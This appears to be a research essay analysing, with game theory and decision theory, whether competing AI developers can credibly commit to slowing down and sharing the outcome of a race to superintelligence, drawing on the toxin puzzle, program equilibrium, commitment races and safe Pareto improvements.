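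A day of illness is worth enduring for a million dollars. But by the afternoon, drinking can't affect whether you get the money, so you will have no reason to do it. You know this at midnight, which makes it hard to intend to drink. Kavka concludes that reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe.

Alice's sharing corresponds to drinking the toxin in Kavka's puzzle. During the race, she may wish that she intended to share, since Bob would then have more reason to slow down. But she can't form the intention just because it would be useful, and if she expects to have no reason to share after winning, she may not be able to form it at all.

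The billionaire's contract rules out tricks such as hypnosis and outside incentives such as hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink. No such rule stops Alice from seeking outside incentives. Kavka also mentions people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves, and who would therefore have a reason to drink. Alice would likewise have a reason to share if she hated breaking her word enough.

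Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, calculates the expected payoffs when the scanner makes mistakes. Suppose the illness is as bad as losing $100,000, and the scanner recognises 90 per cent of true statements and 80 per cent of lies. Someone who intends to drink and says so expects $800,000, while someone who falsely claims to intend it expects $200,000. Honestly intending to drink is therefore the best option, but a rational person who understands the puzzle can't form that intention. Wapner notes that someone who irrationally believed that drinking could affect the earlier payment would do better. By the same logic, the developer who can most sincerely promise to share may be one who hasn't thought hard about what winning will be like.

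### Constrained and resolute people

In *Morals by Agreement*, David Gauthier argues that cooperation can be rational without enforcement. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, the main argument is that it is rational to acquire a disposition to cooperate with people who share it, because this brings the best results you can get in practice. Once you have the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Gauthier calls someone with this disposition a *constrained maximiser*, as opposed to a *straightforward maximiser*, who does whatever benefits them most at the time.

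The disposition benefits a developer only if others can recognise it. If Bob can't tell that Alice is constrained, he has no more reason to slow down. If he is easily fooled, Alice does better by faking the disposition. We can use the prisoner's dilemma above to estimate roughly how well developers would have to read each other. Suppose half of all developers are constrained, and they slow down only when they believe their rival is constrained too. Suppose also, for simplicity, that two constrained developers either recognise each other and both slow down, or fail to and both race. Being constrained is then the better choice only if constrained developers recognise each other more than three times as often as a straightforward developer fools a constrained one. If only a tenth of developers are constrained, they must recognise each other more than seven times as often as they are fooled.

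*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) points out that critics have been most sceptical of Gauthier's idea that people can simply acquire a disposition to keep promises, and that he doesn't specify how they would do so.

The philosopher Edward McClennen (2009), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, discusses Gauthier's claim that it can be rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximising one's own utility. On McClennen's view, a *resolute* person chooses the best plan at the start and later carries it out because it is her plan, even if she would choose differently when starting afresh. A *sophisticated* planner instead predicts what she will want later and rules out any plan she would abandon. If Alice were resolute, she would promise to share and then do so, but if she were sophisticated, she would never count on sharing, because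 she would expect to keep everything once she had won.

Critics reply that people can make such resolutions but can't carry them out, since nothing stops them from reconsidering when the time comes. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* names Gauthier and McClennen as the most prominent dissenters, who hold that ordinary people can win the billionaire's prize.

I think the critics overstate their case, since people often do keep resolutions that require sacrifice. But Alice can't learn much about herself from having given up a weekend or a few thousand dollars to keep a promise. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an online account of the first puzzle, notes that the traveller already knows in the desert whether they will pay, because the puzzle specifies this. Alice isn't given that knowledge, and though she can try to settle the matter by resolving to share, she has never held the kind of power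 that would test her resolution.

### A judge who arrives after the race

In Leake's proposal, Bob doesn't have to read Alice's character himself, because the winner's superintelligence judges the loser after the race. The argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. The winner has a superintelligence that does what the winner asks.
2. The superintelligence can tell whether the loser would have shared, and the loser can't fool it.
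3. The winner asks it to share with a loser who would have shared, and the arrangement lasts.
4. A developer can settle, while the race is still on, whether it would share after winning.
5. Each developer expects all this and values the loser's share enough to slow down for it.

A superintelligence that nobody can fool would prevent a dishonest loser from collecting a share, but it wouldn't make a dishonest winner share. The argument mainly depends on the winner choosing to share and on developers being able to settle that choice in advance, and Alice was already unsure about both.

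Suppose Bob wins and considers keeping everything. If he had lost, Alice's superintelligence would have recognized that he wouldn't share and given him nothing, but he no longer faces that penalty once he has won. He would still share if he were an updateless agent and sharing looked like the best policy before the race was decided, whereas a causal agent in his position wouldn't share unless he had bound himself earlier.

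Leake's procedure therefore needs an unusual decision theory only when the time comes to share. During the race, even if Alice follows causal decision theory, she has a reason to make herself more likely to share, because she hasn't been judged yet and her efforts could improve the judgement.

The result also depends on what the developers expect of each other. If Alice and Bob each think that the other will keep everything, neither has much reason to become a sharer. The winner's superintelligence would then correctly find that the loser wouldn't have shared, and the loser would get nothing.

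### How accurate must the judgement be?

If Bob wins, his superintelligence has to work out what Alice would have done in a situation she never faced. It might have her messages and her company's records, and it could question her. But this evidence comes from a time when she needed other people, so it may be a poor guide to how she would have behaved once she didn't. If winning would have changed her, even a complete understanding of her character during the race might not settle the question. The superintelligence could then give only a probability, and Leake allows for this by adjusting the loser's share.

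A simple case shows how much accuracy is enough. Suppose Alice and Bob both slow down and have an even chance of winning, and each values a share at its square root. Bob, if he wins, will give Alice her share whenever his AI judges that she would have shared. The AI is equally good at recognising people who would share and people who wouldn't. Being a sharer costs Alice something if she wins but improves her chance of receiving a share if she loses. It pays if the AI's accuracy is above

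1/2 + (cost to the winner)/(2 × value to the loser).

| Loser's share | Cost to the winner | Value to the loser | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.1 | 53% |
| 10% | 0.051 | 0.316 | 58% |
| 25% | 0.134 | 0.5 | 63% |
| 50% | 0.293 | 0.707 | 71% |

These figures are not demanding for a superintelligence. Wapner cites estimates that present-day lie detection is 70 to 80 per cent accurate, though detecting a lie is easier than working out what someone would have done with unlimited power. A modest promise again has an advantage, because it needs a less accurate judge. If value is linear in the share, however, the winner gives up exactly as much value by sharing as the loser gains, so being a sharer breaks even with a perfect judge and is a net loss with any less accurate one.

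The table assumes that Bob is a sharer. If he might not be, Alice still has some protection, because her AI will usually refuse a share to someone who wouldn't have given her one. Suppose the promise is an equal split and each side's AI is 90 per cent accurate. Alice does better as a sharer if she thinks Bob is more than about 9 per cent likely to be one too. At 75 per cent accuracy, that threshold rises to about 35 per cent.

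So if developers could choose their dispositions freely, the judge's accuracy would probably not be the main obstacle for those who are risk-averse.

### What Alice can know in time

The judgement comes too late to help Alice decide whether to slow down. During the race, neither she nor Bob has a superintelligence to consult, so she has to guess by ordinary means what he would do if he won. The winner will have the AI, so Alice can use it to find out whether Bob deserved her trust only if she wins, and by then she will already have slowed down.

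Leake answers that anyone who understands the reasoning will see that following the procedure is in their interest, so others can count on them to follow it. This doesn't follow. Bob could understand the reasoning and still reject the decision theory it needs after victory. He could also accept the theory but doubt that Alice does, and so might reasonably decide to race.

Alice's lack of evidence also weakens the functional argument for sharing. Suppose Bob slows down on a hunch that she is trustworthy, but can't tell her from someone who would keep everything. His restraint then doesn't depend on whether she would share, so it gives a functional Alice no reason to share in return. Leake's judge partly fixes this. If Bob's AI would have judged her accurately had he won, the share she would have received does depend on her policy, which gives her a reason to share. But this holds only if Bob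 would have used the AI that way, which again depends on his character.

It is also unclear how anyone could show that one decision depends on another in the way the theory requires. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators doing the same sum. But they acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason about a decision procedure producing an output it does not in fact produce, which they call the theory's main drawback. The comparison works well for two copies of one program, but it is much less clear how far Alice's conclusion depends on one reached by an AI that Bob's company builds years later.

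### When somebody else inherits the promise

Most of these arguments are about one person who stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) focuses on people whose separate choices serve their lasting concerns badly. It sets aside people who change so much over time that they have no lasting concerns, since inconsistent choices may then be inevitable. A company with new owners and a new chief executive may be closer to this second case.

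Suppose Alice is perfectly resolute, but the day after she wins, her board replaces her with Carol, who follows causal decision theory. Carol didn't make the plan and can gain nothing by carrying it out. If Alice had a 50 per cent chance of staying in charge, and nobody who might replace her would share, then the probability that her side would share was also 50 per cent. An accurate judge working for Bob should use that figure instead of the near certainty that Alice's character alone would suggest. So the less control Alice expects to keep, the less her good intentions help her bargain with Bob.

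Carol might not share even if she followed functional decision theory, because she would consider what had depended on her own policy. Nothing would have depended on it if Bob had considered only Alice's character when he decided to slow down, and his AI would have done the same when setting her share.

If the successor is an AI, Alice may be able to build her promise into it. Yudkowsky and Soares report that an agent who uses causal decision theory and can rewrite her own decision procedure will stop using the theory for future dilemmas but keep using it for those already under way. If Alice is such an agent, she would want her AI to honour promises when somebody has yet to judge whether it will. She would have no such reason to make it honour a promise Bob had already relied on, if nothing more depended on it. Leake's judgement is still to come, so it gives her a reason to build an AI that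 shares. She could still change the AI after winning, if it let her.

### Programs that read each other's code

Two computer programs could, in principle, read each other's code before either acts. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a 2004 result by Moshe Tennenholtz that relies on this, known as *program equilibrium*. In Alice and Bob's case, each submits a program that will choose between slowing and racing. Alice's program slows if Bob's code is identical to its own, and races otherwise.

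Alice's program slows if Bob submits the same program and races if he submits any other. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each gets 0.5 if both slow, while Bob gets at most 0.3 if Alice's program races. Neither can gain by changing programs, so slowing together is an equilibrium even though they play only once and no court enforces the result.

Testing for identical code is fragile. If Bob's program contained one extra blank space, Alice's would race against it, even if the two programs would otherwise behave identically. DiGiovanni and Clifton build on a more robust design by Caspar Oesterheld. Such a program cooperates immediately with a small probability. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. The small chance of immediate cooperation keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

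Reading a rival's program doesn't reveal everything that matters. In an example from DiGiovanni and Clifton, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors assess its army, but it refuses because they would also discover its weak point. A developer might likewise refuse inspections because they could expose its trade secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that programs can overcome this problem if each discloses private information only to programs that will disclose and cooperate in return.

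Even perfectly readable programs would allow more than one equilibrium. Two programs that always race are also best responses to each other, and different programs could enforce different divisions of the outcome, so the developers would still have to agree on terms.

DiGiovanni and Clifton describe the transparency and commitment that their results require as "inaccessible to current systems". Humans and companies lack them too. A company can show a rival its charter and contracts, but these don't determine what it will do the way code determines what a program does. Its leaders can't show the rival their reasoning directly, and they may change their minds afterwards. Publishing the numbers that make up an AI model wouldn't solve this, because nobody can yet reliably use them to predict how a large model will behave in every situation.

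In Tennenholtz's game, the program that the other side reads is also the one that acts. To make the slowdown promise this way, Alice would have to let such a program control her company's pace for as long as the race lasted. The sharing promise would require the program to stay in control after she had won, when she might be able to rewrite it.

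## Could the developers agree on the terms?

Even if Alice and Bob could bind themselves and their successors perfectly, so that neither doubted the other's promises, they would still have to decide what to promise. DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, described the promise to share in Leake's proposal as cheap talk and raised this as a separate objection in the same comment.

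His toy model is the earlier game of Chicken, in which catastrophe is certain if both developers race. Alice might therefore commit to racing and expect Bob to slow down, because a 20 per cent chance of winning is better for him than certain death. Bob might commit to racing for the same reason. If both do, the catastrophe happens even though neither has broken a promise.

Alice and Bob can both end up racing even if neither is very confident that the other will slow down. With these payoffs, Alice does better by racing if she thinks Bob is more than 40 per cent likely to slow down. If each thinks the other is 50 per cent likely to do so, both race.

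### Many stable deals

Conditional commitments allow many more outcomes. Suppose, as in the program equilibrium described earlier, each developer submits a program that slows down and splits the outcome in a fixed proportion if the other program is identical, and races otherwise. If Bob submits a different program, Alice's will race, and his best response is to slow down, which is worth 0.2 to him if value is linear in the share. Any split that gives each developer at least 20 per cent is therefore an equilibrium. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where both get 0.3 if both race, each needs at least 30 per cent.

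An equal split is the obvious choice when the two sides are alike. But DiGiovanni points out that when they differ, several outcomes can look fair. If Alice has a 70 per cent chance of winning the race, she may think she deserves 70 per cent of the outcome, while Bob may think half is fair.

Even sophisticated ideas of fairness can clash. *The Commitment Races problem*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical case in which two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and fight an all-out war.

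The two solutions are rules for dividing a benefit. Nash's rule picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose Alice values a share at its square root, Bob values a share in proportion to its size, and both get nothing if they disagree. Alice's fair share is then 33 per cent under Nash's rule and 38 per cent under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. If she insists on 38 per cent and Bob insists on the 67 per cent that Nash's rule gives him, their demands add up to 105 per cent of the benefit.

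### Two demands for 60 per cent

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, gives a simpler example in its research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's.

Suppose Alice and Bob each bind their successor to demand either 40 or 60 per cent of the outcome. If both successors demand 40, they split the remaining 20 equally. If both demand 60, they fail to agree and race, which is certain to cause a catastrophe.

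| | Bob demands 40% | Bob demands 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice demands 40%** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| **Alice demands 60%** | 0.6, 0.4 | 0, 0 |

This is Chicken again, this time over shares. Alice does better by demanding 60 per cent if she thinks Bob is more than 80 per cent likely to demand 40 per cent. If a race were less deadly and gave each developer 0.3 instead of 0, she would demand 60 per cent whenever she thought Bob was more than 50 per cent likely to demand 40 per cent, so a less dangerous race can encourage tougher bargaining.

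### Racing to commit first

In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. *The Commitment Races problem* argues that agents who care only about consequences will want to make such commitments as early as possible, because anyone who learns of a commitment before choosing has to adapt to it. The agents would all benefit from thinking longer before committing, but each fears that another will commit first.

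Alice and Bob could avoid a clash if one of them waited to see the other's demand and then chose a compatible one. But if Alice knows that Bob is waiting, she can demand almost 80 per cent, since he would get only 0.2 if she raced and he slowed. Waiting protects Bob from catastrophe but leaves him with little more than 0.2. If he instead commits to 60 per cent without seeing her demand, he does better on average than by waiting, as long as there is more than about a one-in-three chance that Alice has demanded 40 per cent or less.

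Bob could also demand 60 per cent but promise to back down if Alice's demand was incompatible with his. This may fail because Alice has a reason to demand more if she sees that he will back down, as the Center on Long-Term Risk explains. He may therefore prefer a demand that he can't withdraw.

Alice could also give in only some of the time. If she accepts a demand for 60 per cent five times out of six, and the two race otherwise, Bob's expected payoff from making the demand is 0.5, the same as from an equal split. If she accepts slightly less often, he does worse than with an equal split. But this deters him only if he learns of her policy before he locks in his demand. If he has already locked it in, she faces a one in six chance of catastrophe.

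Committing first gives a developer an advantage only if the other learns of the commitment before choosing. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes an agent who wants to follow a careful policy but can't yet make it binding. Until she can, she might refuse news of the other side's commitments so that it can't influence her by committing early. This is risky because the other side may do the same.

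Human executives are probably less likely than AI systems to get stuck in this way. If Alice publicly makes a final demand, she can withdraw it the next day, and Bob knows this. Her threats are less believable for the same reason that her promise to share is unreliable. *The Commitment Races problem* predicts that AI systems will be able to make much firmer threats, because someone could write them into an AI's code. The essay leaves open whether this will be a big problem, but the risk would grow if companies let their AIs bargain for them.

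### When pessimism confirms itself

Alice and Bob might race even if they agreed on shares. Another reader of Leake's proposal objected that a developer will race if it starts out believing that its rival will punish restraint or reward it too little. Alice might believe this because she doubts that Bob is rational, or because she thinks his company will make the decision without him.

In the earlier example of equal shares and square-root value, Alice does better by slowing down if she expects Bob both to slow down and to share. If she expects him to break either promise, she races.

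If both then race, Alice never finds out whether Bob would have rewarded her for slowing down, so she may stay pessimistic even if she was wrong about him. She might learn something about him from their other dealings, but probably none of those had comparable stakes.

### Agreeing on what to do about disagreement

Alice and Bob may find it easier to agree on a fallback in case they can't settle the terms. A Pareto improvement is a change that benefits at least one party and harms none. A *safe Pareto improvement* changes how the parties bargain so that each ends up at least as well off as without the change, whatever strategies they started with.

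Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, consider players who let representatives play a game for them. By default, each player would tell their representative to play as well as possible. The players could instead agree to rule out some strategies and to have the representatives value outcomes differently than the players do. Oesterheld and Conitzer look for instructions that are certain to leave nobody worse off than the default instructions would, without estimating how the representatives are likely to play.

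In an example from Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, two parties who would otherwise fight over territory commit in advance to hold a lottery for it. Each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war, so the stronger side keeps its advantage without a fight.

Alice and Bob could likewise agree that if their demands clash, both will keep going slowly and draw lots for the whole outcome. If they were equally likely to win a race, each would expect 0.5 from a clash instead of 0.

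But the lottery also makes demanding 60 per cent safer. If Bob demands 40 per cent, Alice gets 0.6 instead of 0.5 by demanding 60 per cent. If he demands 60 per cent, she gets 0.5 from the lottery instead of the 0.4 she would get by giving in. So she has a reason to demand 60 per cent either way. If Bob foresees this, he may refuse to join the arrangement. If Alice has already locked in the higher demand, a catastrophe then becomes more likely.

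For this reason, the Center on Long-Term Risk considers requiring each side to make the same demand it would make if the other did not join. A stricter rule would require each side to make the demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other would not join. Suppose an agent demands 60 per cent whether or not its rival joins, but would have demanded only 50 if it had known the rival would refuse. It satisfies the first rule but breaks the second. The Center has not settled whether the stricter rule is necessary.

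### What the parties can guarantee themselves

The two sides could also disagree about the fallback. Alice might want a lottery that reflects her lead, while Bob wants an even coin toss. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, propose a way to limit the damage. Each side submits a program containing its original demand and a rule for renegotiating, and the programs then work as follows:

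1. Each program checks that the other can renegotiate too.
2. They work out what would happen if both stuck to their original demands.
3. If this would be wasteful, each announces a set of outcomes that it would accept instead, which can depend on the other program's rule.
4. If the two sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap that they can't improve for one side without hurting the other. If the sets don't overlap, both programs stick to their original demands.

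Under certain assumptions, this guarantees each side at least its lowest payoff among the *efficient* outcomes, meaning those in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In an example from the paper, two AI assistants each choose one of three meeting slots, and both get 0 if they choose different ones. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to both. The first two slots are efficient, and each side gets at least 1 in both, so each is guaranteed at least 1.

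Each side can safely offer this much because the other side gains nothing by being stubborn. Bob's fallback payoff, for example, is no better than the least he could get in an efficient deal.

In the version of Chicken without sharing, the worst efficient outcome for either developer is to slow down while the other races, so Alice and Bob would each be guaranteed at least 0.2, compared with 0 if both raced. But once they can divide the outcome however they like, one efficient outcome gives everything to Bob. The result then guarantees Alice only as much as she values Bob's total victory. If she values it at 0.3, she is guaranteed at least 0.3, but if she considers it as bad as a catastrophe, she is guaranteed nothing better than a catastrophe. The guarantee therefore protects developers least when they are bitter rivals. Macé and colleagues conclude that two sides would avoid mutual annihilation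 if both preferred giving in to any demand over being annihilated.

The result also assumes that each side can read the other's program exactly, knows how both value every outcome, and chooses its program without expecting to influence the other's choice. Each must believe that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an AI might instead rely on a crude signal and demand more from any program that renegotiates. It also reports that the published procedure has a flaw because it offers the fallback even to programs that bargain more aggressively when the fallback is available. The organisation thinks this is easy to fix but has not confirmed that.

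### Developers who cannot read each other

Human developers don't meet these conditions, since they can't read each other the way programs can. Becoming slightly more transparent might not help them either, because transparency makes threats more credible as well as promises. DiGiovanni and some colleagues are unsure whether a small increase in transparency would help cooperation.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe improvements that don't depend on reading code. These rely on promises whose breach the other side can observe, such as a promise never to take a certain action. For example, if Bob could tell from outside when Alice was using a particular data centre, she could promise not to train models there. Such a promise is useful only while Bob can still respond to a breach.

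A lottery has the same weakness, since the loser of the draw might reject the result. The developers must also agree on the odds. If Alice gives herself a 70 per cent chance of winning a race and Bob gives himself 50 per cent, they will argue about the odds instead of the shares.

As a simpler fallback, the developers could keep the slowdown going while they argue about sharing. In the examples above, each developer gets 0.5 by slowing down even if the winner keeps everything, so they can avoid the worst outcome without agreeing on shares. They would only have to check each other's pace, not predict what a successor will do after winning. But this fallback suits the leader better. If Bob has only a 10 per cent chance of winning a slow race, he may refuse to slow down until Alice promises him a share, because his threat to race is his only leverage.

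## Does a higher chance of compliance change the decision?

If Alice and Bob can't guarantee their promises, they can still try to make them more likely to hold. Whether that changes Alice's choice depends on which game she is in. In Chicken, a more reliable rival gives her more reason to race. The thresholds below are new calculations based on the invented payoffs in the earlier tables, not published results. As before, a lone racer wins 80 per cent of the time unless otherwise stated.

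### A rival who is more likely to slow

Let *q* be the probability that Bob keeps the slowdown promise, and leave sharing aside for now. By slowing, Alice expects 0.5*q* + 0.2σ(1 − *q*). By racing, she expects 0.8σ*q* + 0.5*d*(1 − *q*). The four games from the earlier tables give these results:

| Game | σ | *d* | When slowing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1 | 0.6 | Never |
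| **Stag Hunt** | 0.6 | 0.3 | *q* above 0.6 |
| **Chicken** | 1 | 0 | *q* below 0.4 |
| **Slowing is always best** | 0.6 | 0.2 | Always |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Alice gains more from racing when Bob is more likely to slow. Her advantage from racing is 0.1 if he is certain to race and 0.3 if he is certain to slow. In Chicken, Alice slows only because she fears that Bob will race, so if he convinces her that he is cautious, she no longer has a reason to slow.

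*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applies the same test to AI companies, weighting each payoff by the probability that the other company cooperates. It lists five changes that encourage cooperation: greater trust that the other company will cooperate, a better result when both cooperate, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperator, and a worse result when neither cooperates. But it notes that in games like Chicken, more trust discourages cooperation.

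In the Stag Hunt, small changes like these can greatly reduce the trust Alice needs to slow down. If she got 0.53 instead of 0.5 when both slow, she would need a *q* of only about 0.38. If she instead got an extra 0.03 when she slows and Bob races, slowing would be at least as good as racing at any *q*.

Alice's choice between racing and slowing may also matter much less to her than to other people. Suppose her estimate of *q* in the Stag Hunt rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so that she switches from racing to slowing. At 0.7, slowing is worth 0.386 to her and racing 0.381, so she hardly benefits from switching. But if her estimate is right, switching cuts the chance of catastrophe from 49 per cent to 12 per cent.

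### A rival who responds to what Alice does

These thresholds assume that Bob is equally likely to slow whatever Alice does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, Alice needs two probabilities: the chance that Bob slows if she slows, and the chance that he slows if she races.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose Bob will certainly race if Alice does. Slowing is then better for her if he is more than a third likely to slow when she does. If there is a 20 per cent chance that he will slow even when she races, slowing is better for her only if he is more than two thirds likely to slow when she does. If the chance that he will slow when she races is 40 per cent or more, she should race even if he is certain to slow when she does.

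The difference is just as large in Chicken. If Bob is 90 per cent likely to slow whatever Alice does, she expects 0.72 by racing and 0.47 by slowing. If he is still 90 per cent likely to slow when she slows, but only 30 per cent likely when she races, she expects 0.24 by racing, which is less than the 0.47 she still expects by slowing. So Bob does better if Alice expects him to match her choice than if she expects him to be cautious whatever she does.

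Real rivals may slow only a little when one company slows down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three companies that each choose what share of their computing power to put into capability research. If one company adopts the share that a common rule would set, its rivals move only part of the way toward that share. Their response depends on the prize, and they may not slow at all.

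### A winner who is more likely to share

Now suppose Bob is certain to slow, and he and Alice have agreed to split the outcome equally if neither races. Each values a share at the square root of its size. Let *c* be the probability that the winner's side keeps that agreement, whichever side wins.

Slowing is worth 0.5 + 0.207*c* to Alice. The 0.5 is the value of her even chance of winning everything, and the 0.207 is what she gains if she has a guaranteed half instead. Racing is worth 0.8σ, since a racer neither owes nor receives a share. The middle column of the table gives the *c* above which slowing is better than racing. The last column gives the same threshold if a lone racer wins only 70 per cent of the time.

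| σ | *c* needed if a lone racer wins 80% | *c* needed if a lone racer wins 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | None | None |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | None |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | No *c* is enough | 0.63 |

In the middle column, the reliability of sharing affects the decision only when σ is between 0.625 and about 0.88. These are the earlier thresholds for no sharing and for a promise that is certain to hold, respectively.

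If value is linear in the share, *c* cancels out and slowing is worth 0.5 however reliable the promise is. This happens only because the agreement excludes racers. If the winner owes everyone an equal share, including those who raced, a reliable promise also reduces what a racer can gain. With linear value and σ at 0.8, slowing is then better than racing once *c* exceeds 0.58. With square-root value and σ at 0.9, *c* must exceed 0.76, whereas no value of *c* was high enough when racers got nothing. But this rule is more demanding, so *c* itself may be lower.

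All of this assumes that slowing reduces the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which waiting has no effect on the chance of a global catastrophe. In that model, the severity of the catastrophe doesn't affect a player's threshold for deploying AI. If slowing didn't reduce the risk for Alice and Bob either, the risk would reduce every payoff in their table by the same proportion. For Alice, an equal split that was certain to hold would be worth 0.707 of what remained, and racing would be worth 0.8 of it, so she would race at any *c*.

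### When the two promises interact

A more reliable sharing promise can change the type of game. Suppose σ is 0.8 and *d* is 0.3. Without sharing, the game is Chicken. Racing is better if Bob slows (0.64 against 0.5), and slowing is slightly better if he races (0.16 against 0.15). If *c* is above 0.68, slowing is better whatever Bob does. The next table shows the payoffs when *c* is 0.8.

| | Bob slows | Bob races |
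|---|---|---|
| **Alice slows** | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.16, 0.64 |
| **Alice races** | 0.64, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.15 |

The order in which the developers build up the two kinds of reliability therefore matters. In this game, Alice slows only if *q* is below about 0.07 when there is no sharing, or below about 0.22 when *c* is 0.5. Once *c* passes 0.68, she slows whatever she believes about Bob. Before then, making his slowdown more reliable could lead her to race.

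If *d* is 0.5 instead, the game starts as a prisoner's dilemma, and a sufficiently reliable sharing promise turns it into a Stag Hunt. Alice then needs both promises to be fairly reliable:

| *c* | Lowest *q* at which Alice slows |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | No *q* is enough |
| 0.7 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.57 |

Even a sharing promise that is certain to hold leaves Alice racing if she thinks Bob is only as likely as not to slow.

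### Making it harder to win by cheating

When σ is 0.8, cutting a lone racer's chance of winning from 80 to 70 per cent lowers the required *c* from 0.68 to 0.29. Monitoring could lower that chance by giving the other side time to respond, as it does in Gan's model of two countries.

This also helps if Bob races, because Alice now has a 30 per cent chance of beating him while slowing. In the last example, where *d* is 0.5, Alice would not slow at any *q* if *c* were 0.5 and a lone racer won 80 per cent of the time. If a lone racer wins 70 per cent of the time, Alice slows when *q* is above about 0.19.

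Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on AI chips that can prove how their owners use them, reach a similar condition for agreements between states. They give continued cooperation a value of 1. Cheating is unattractive if the value of winning, the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the cheat's chance of winning multiply to less than 1. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the cheat's chance of winning must stay below 74 per cent. If the risk is above one third, cheating never pays, however likely the cheat is to win. (The formula they print for this cut-off would make it two thirds, but that doesn't follow from their condition.)

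On their scale, winning is worth 2 to Alice if nobody shares and about 1.41 if an equal split is certain. Their figure of 1.5 corresponds to a *c* of about 0.8, so their example already assumes that states value cooperation much more than an even chance of total victory. Aarne and Petrie expect quick detection to keep the cheat's chance of winning fairly close to 50 per cent. At exactly 50 per cent, Alice would gain nothing by racing while Bob slows, and she wouldn't need a sharing promise.

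### Binding one's own successors

So far, both sides have been equally likely to share. Now let *h* be the probability that Alice's successors share if she wins, and *p* the probability that Bob's successors share if he wins. If both developers slow, Alice expects

0.5 − 0.146*h* + 0.354*p*.

Raising *h* by itself makes her worse off, because she would otherwise keep everything when she wins. She makes up the loss only if *p* rises by more than 0.41 points for each point of *h*, or if binding her successors makes Bob more likely to slow down. If value is linear, *p* has to rise by more than one point for each point of *h*.

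The commenter on Leake's post thought Alice had a reason to make her successors more likely to share, which is true only under certain conditions. If Alice has firmly decided to race, and racers neither owe nor receive a share, what her successors would do makes no difference. If she might slow down, she has such a reason only if *p* or *q* changes with *h*.

Leake's judge could make *p* depend on *h*. Suppose both are 0.5 and σ is 0.8, so slowing is worth 0.604 to Alice and racing against a Bob who slows is worth 0.64. If she binds her successors, raising *h* to 0.8, and this raises *p* to 0.74, slowing becomes worth about 0.645. This changes her decision from racing to slowing, but increases her payoff by only about 0.005.

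Bob's side must also be willing to act on the judgement. Suppose Alice binds her successors to share with anyone who had slowed. Even with a perfect judge, this is worthwhile only if Bob's side is more than 41 per cent likely to reward her for it. With a judge that is 90 per cent accurate, the threshold rises to about 52 per cent. It was only about 9 per cent in the earlier calculation, because Alice's own AI also judged Bob. She should therefore bind her successors to share only with a rival whose side would have done the same, so that they share mostly in cases where her promise could also have earned her something.

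By binding her successors, Alice can also influence Bob before the race is over. Each point of *h* helps him more than twice as much as it hurts her. Suppose σ is 0.7, *h* and *p* are both 0.5, and Alice expects Bob to slow with probability 0.6. Raising *h* then benefits her if *q* rises by more than about 0.19 points for each point of *h*, even if *p* stays the same.

But Alice can bind her own side too tightly. With σ at 0.7 and *p* at 0.5, both developers slowing is an equilibrium only if *h* is between about 0.38 and 0.80. Below that range, Bob expects too little from Alice and would rather race. Above it, Alice would rather race because she would give up much more than she could expect to receive. If σ is 0.8 and *p* is still 0.5, no value of *h* satisfies both of them, so they would have to make both sides more reliable together.

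Bob must also be able to see what Alice has done. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies someone who offers a contract and may later break it. In one example, a borrower's collateral determines how much she can credibly promise to repay. If lenders can't see the collateral, then under a standard restriction on what they may infer from her offer, she does no better than the borrower with the least collateral. Borrowers with little collateral would copy any offer that earned better terms, unless copying it would leave them worse off.

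If this result carries over to Alice, she won't make Bob more likely to slow by privately raising *h* from 0.5 to 0.9, because he will treat her as the least reliable developer she might be. Proving to him that *h* is at least 0.4 would be more useful. Li concludes that disclosure helps only by ruling out the worst case. However, the result is for a single contract, and Li notes that earlier models of repeated relationships reached the opposite conclusion. The result also doesn't apply to a judge who will discover *h* after the race.

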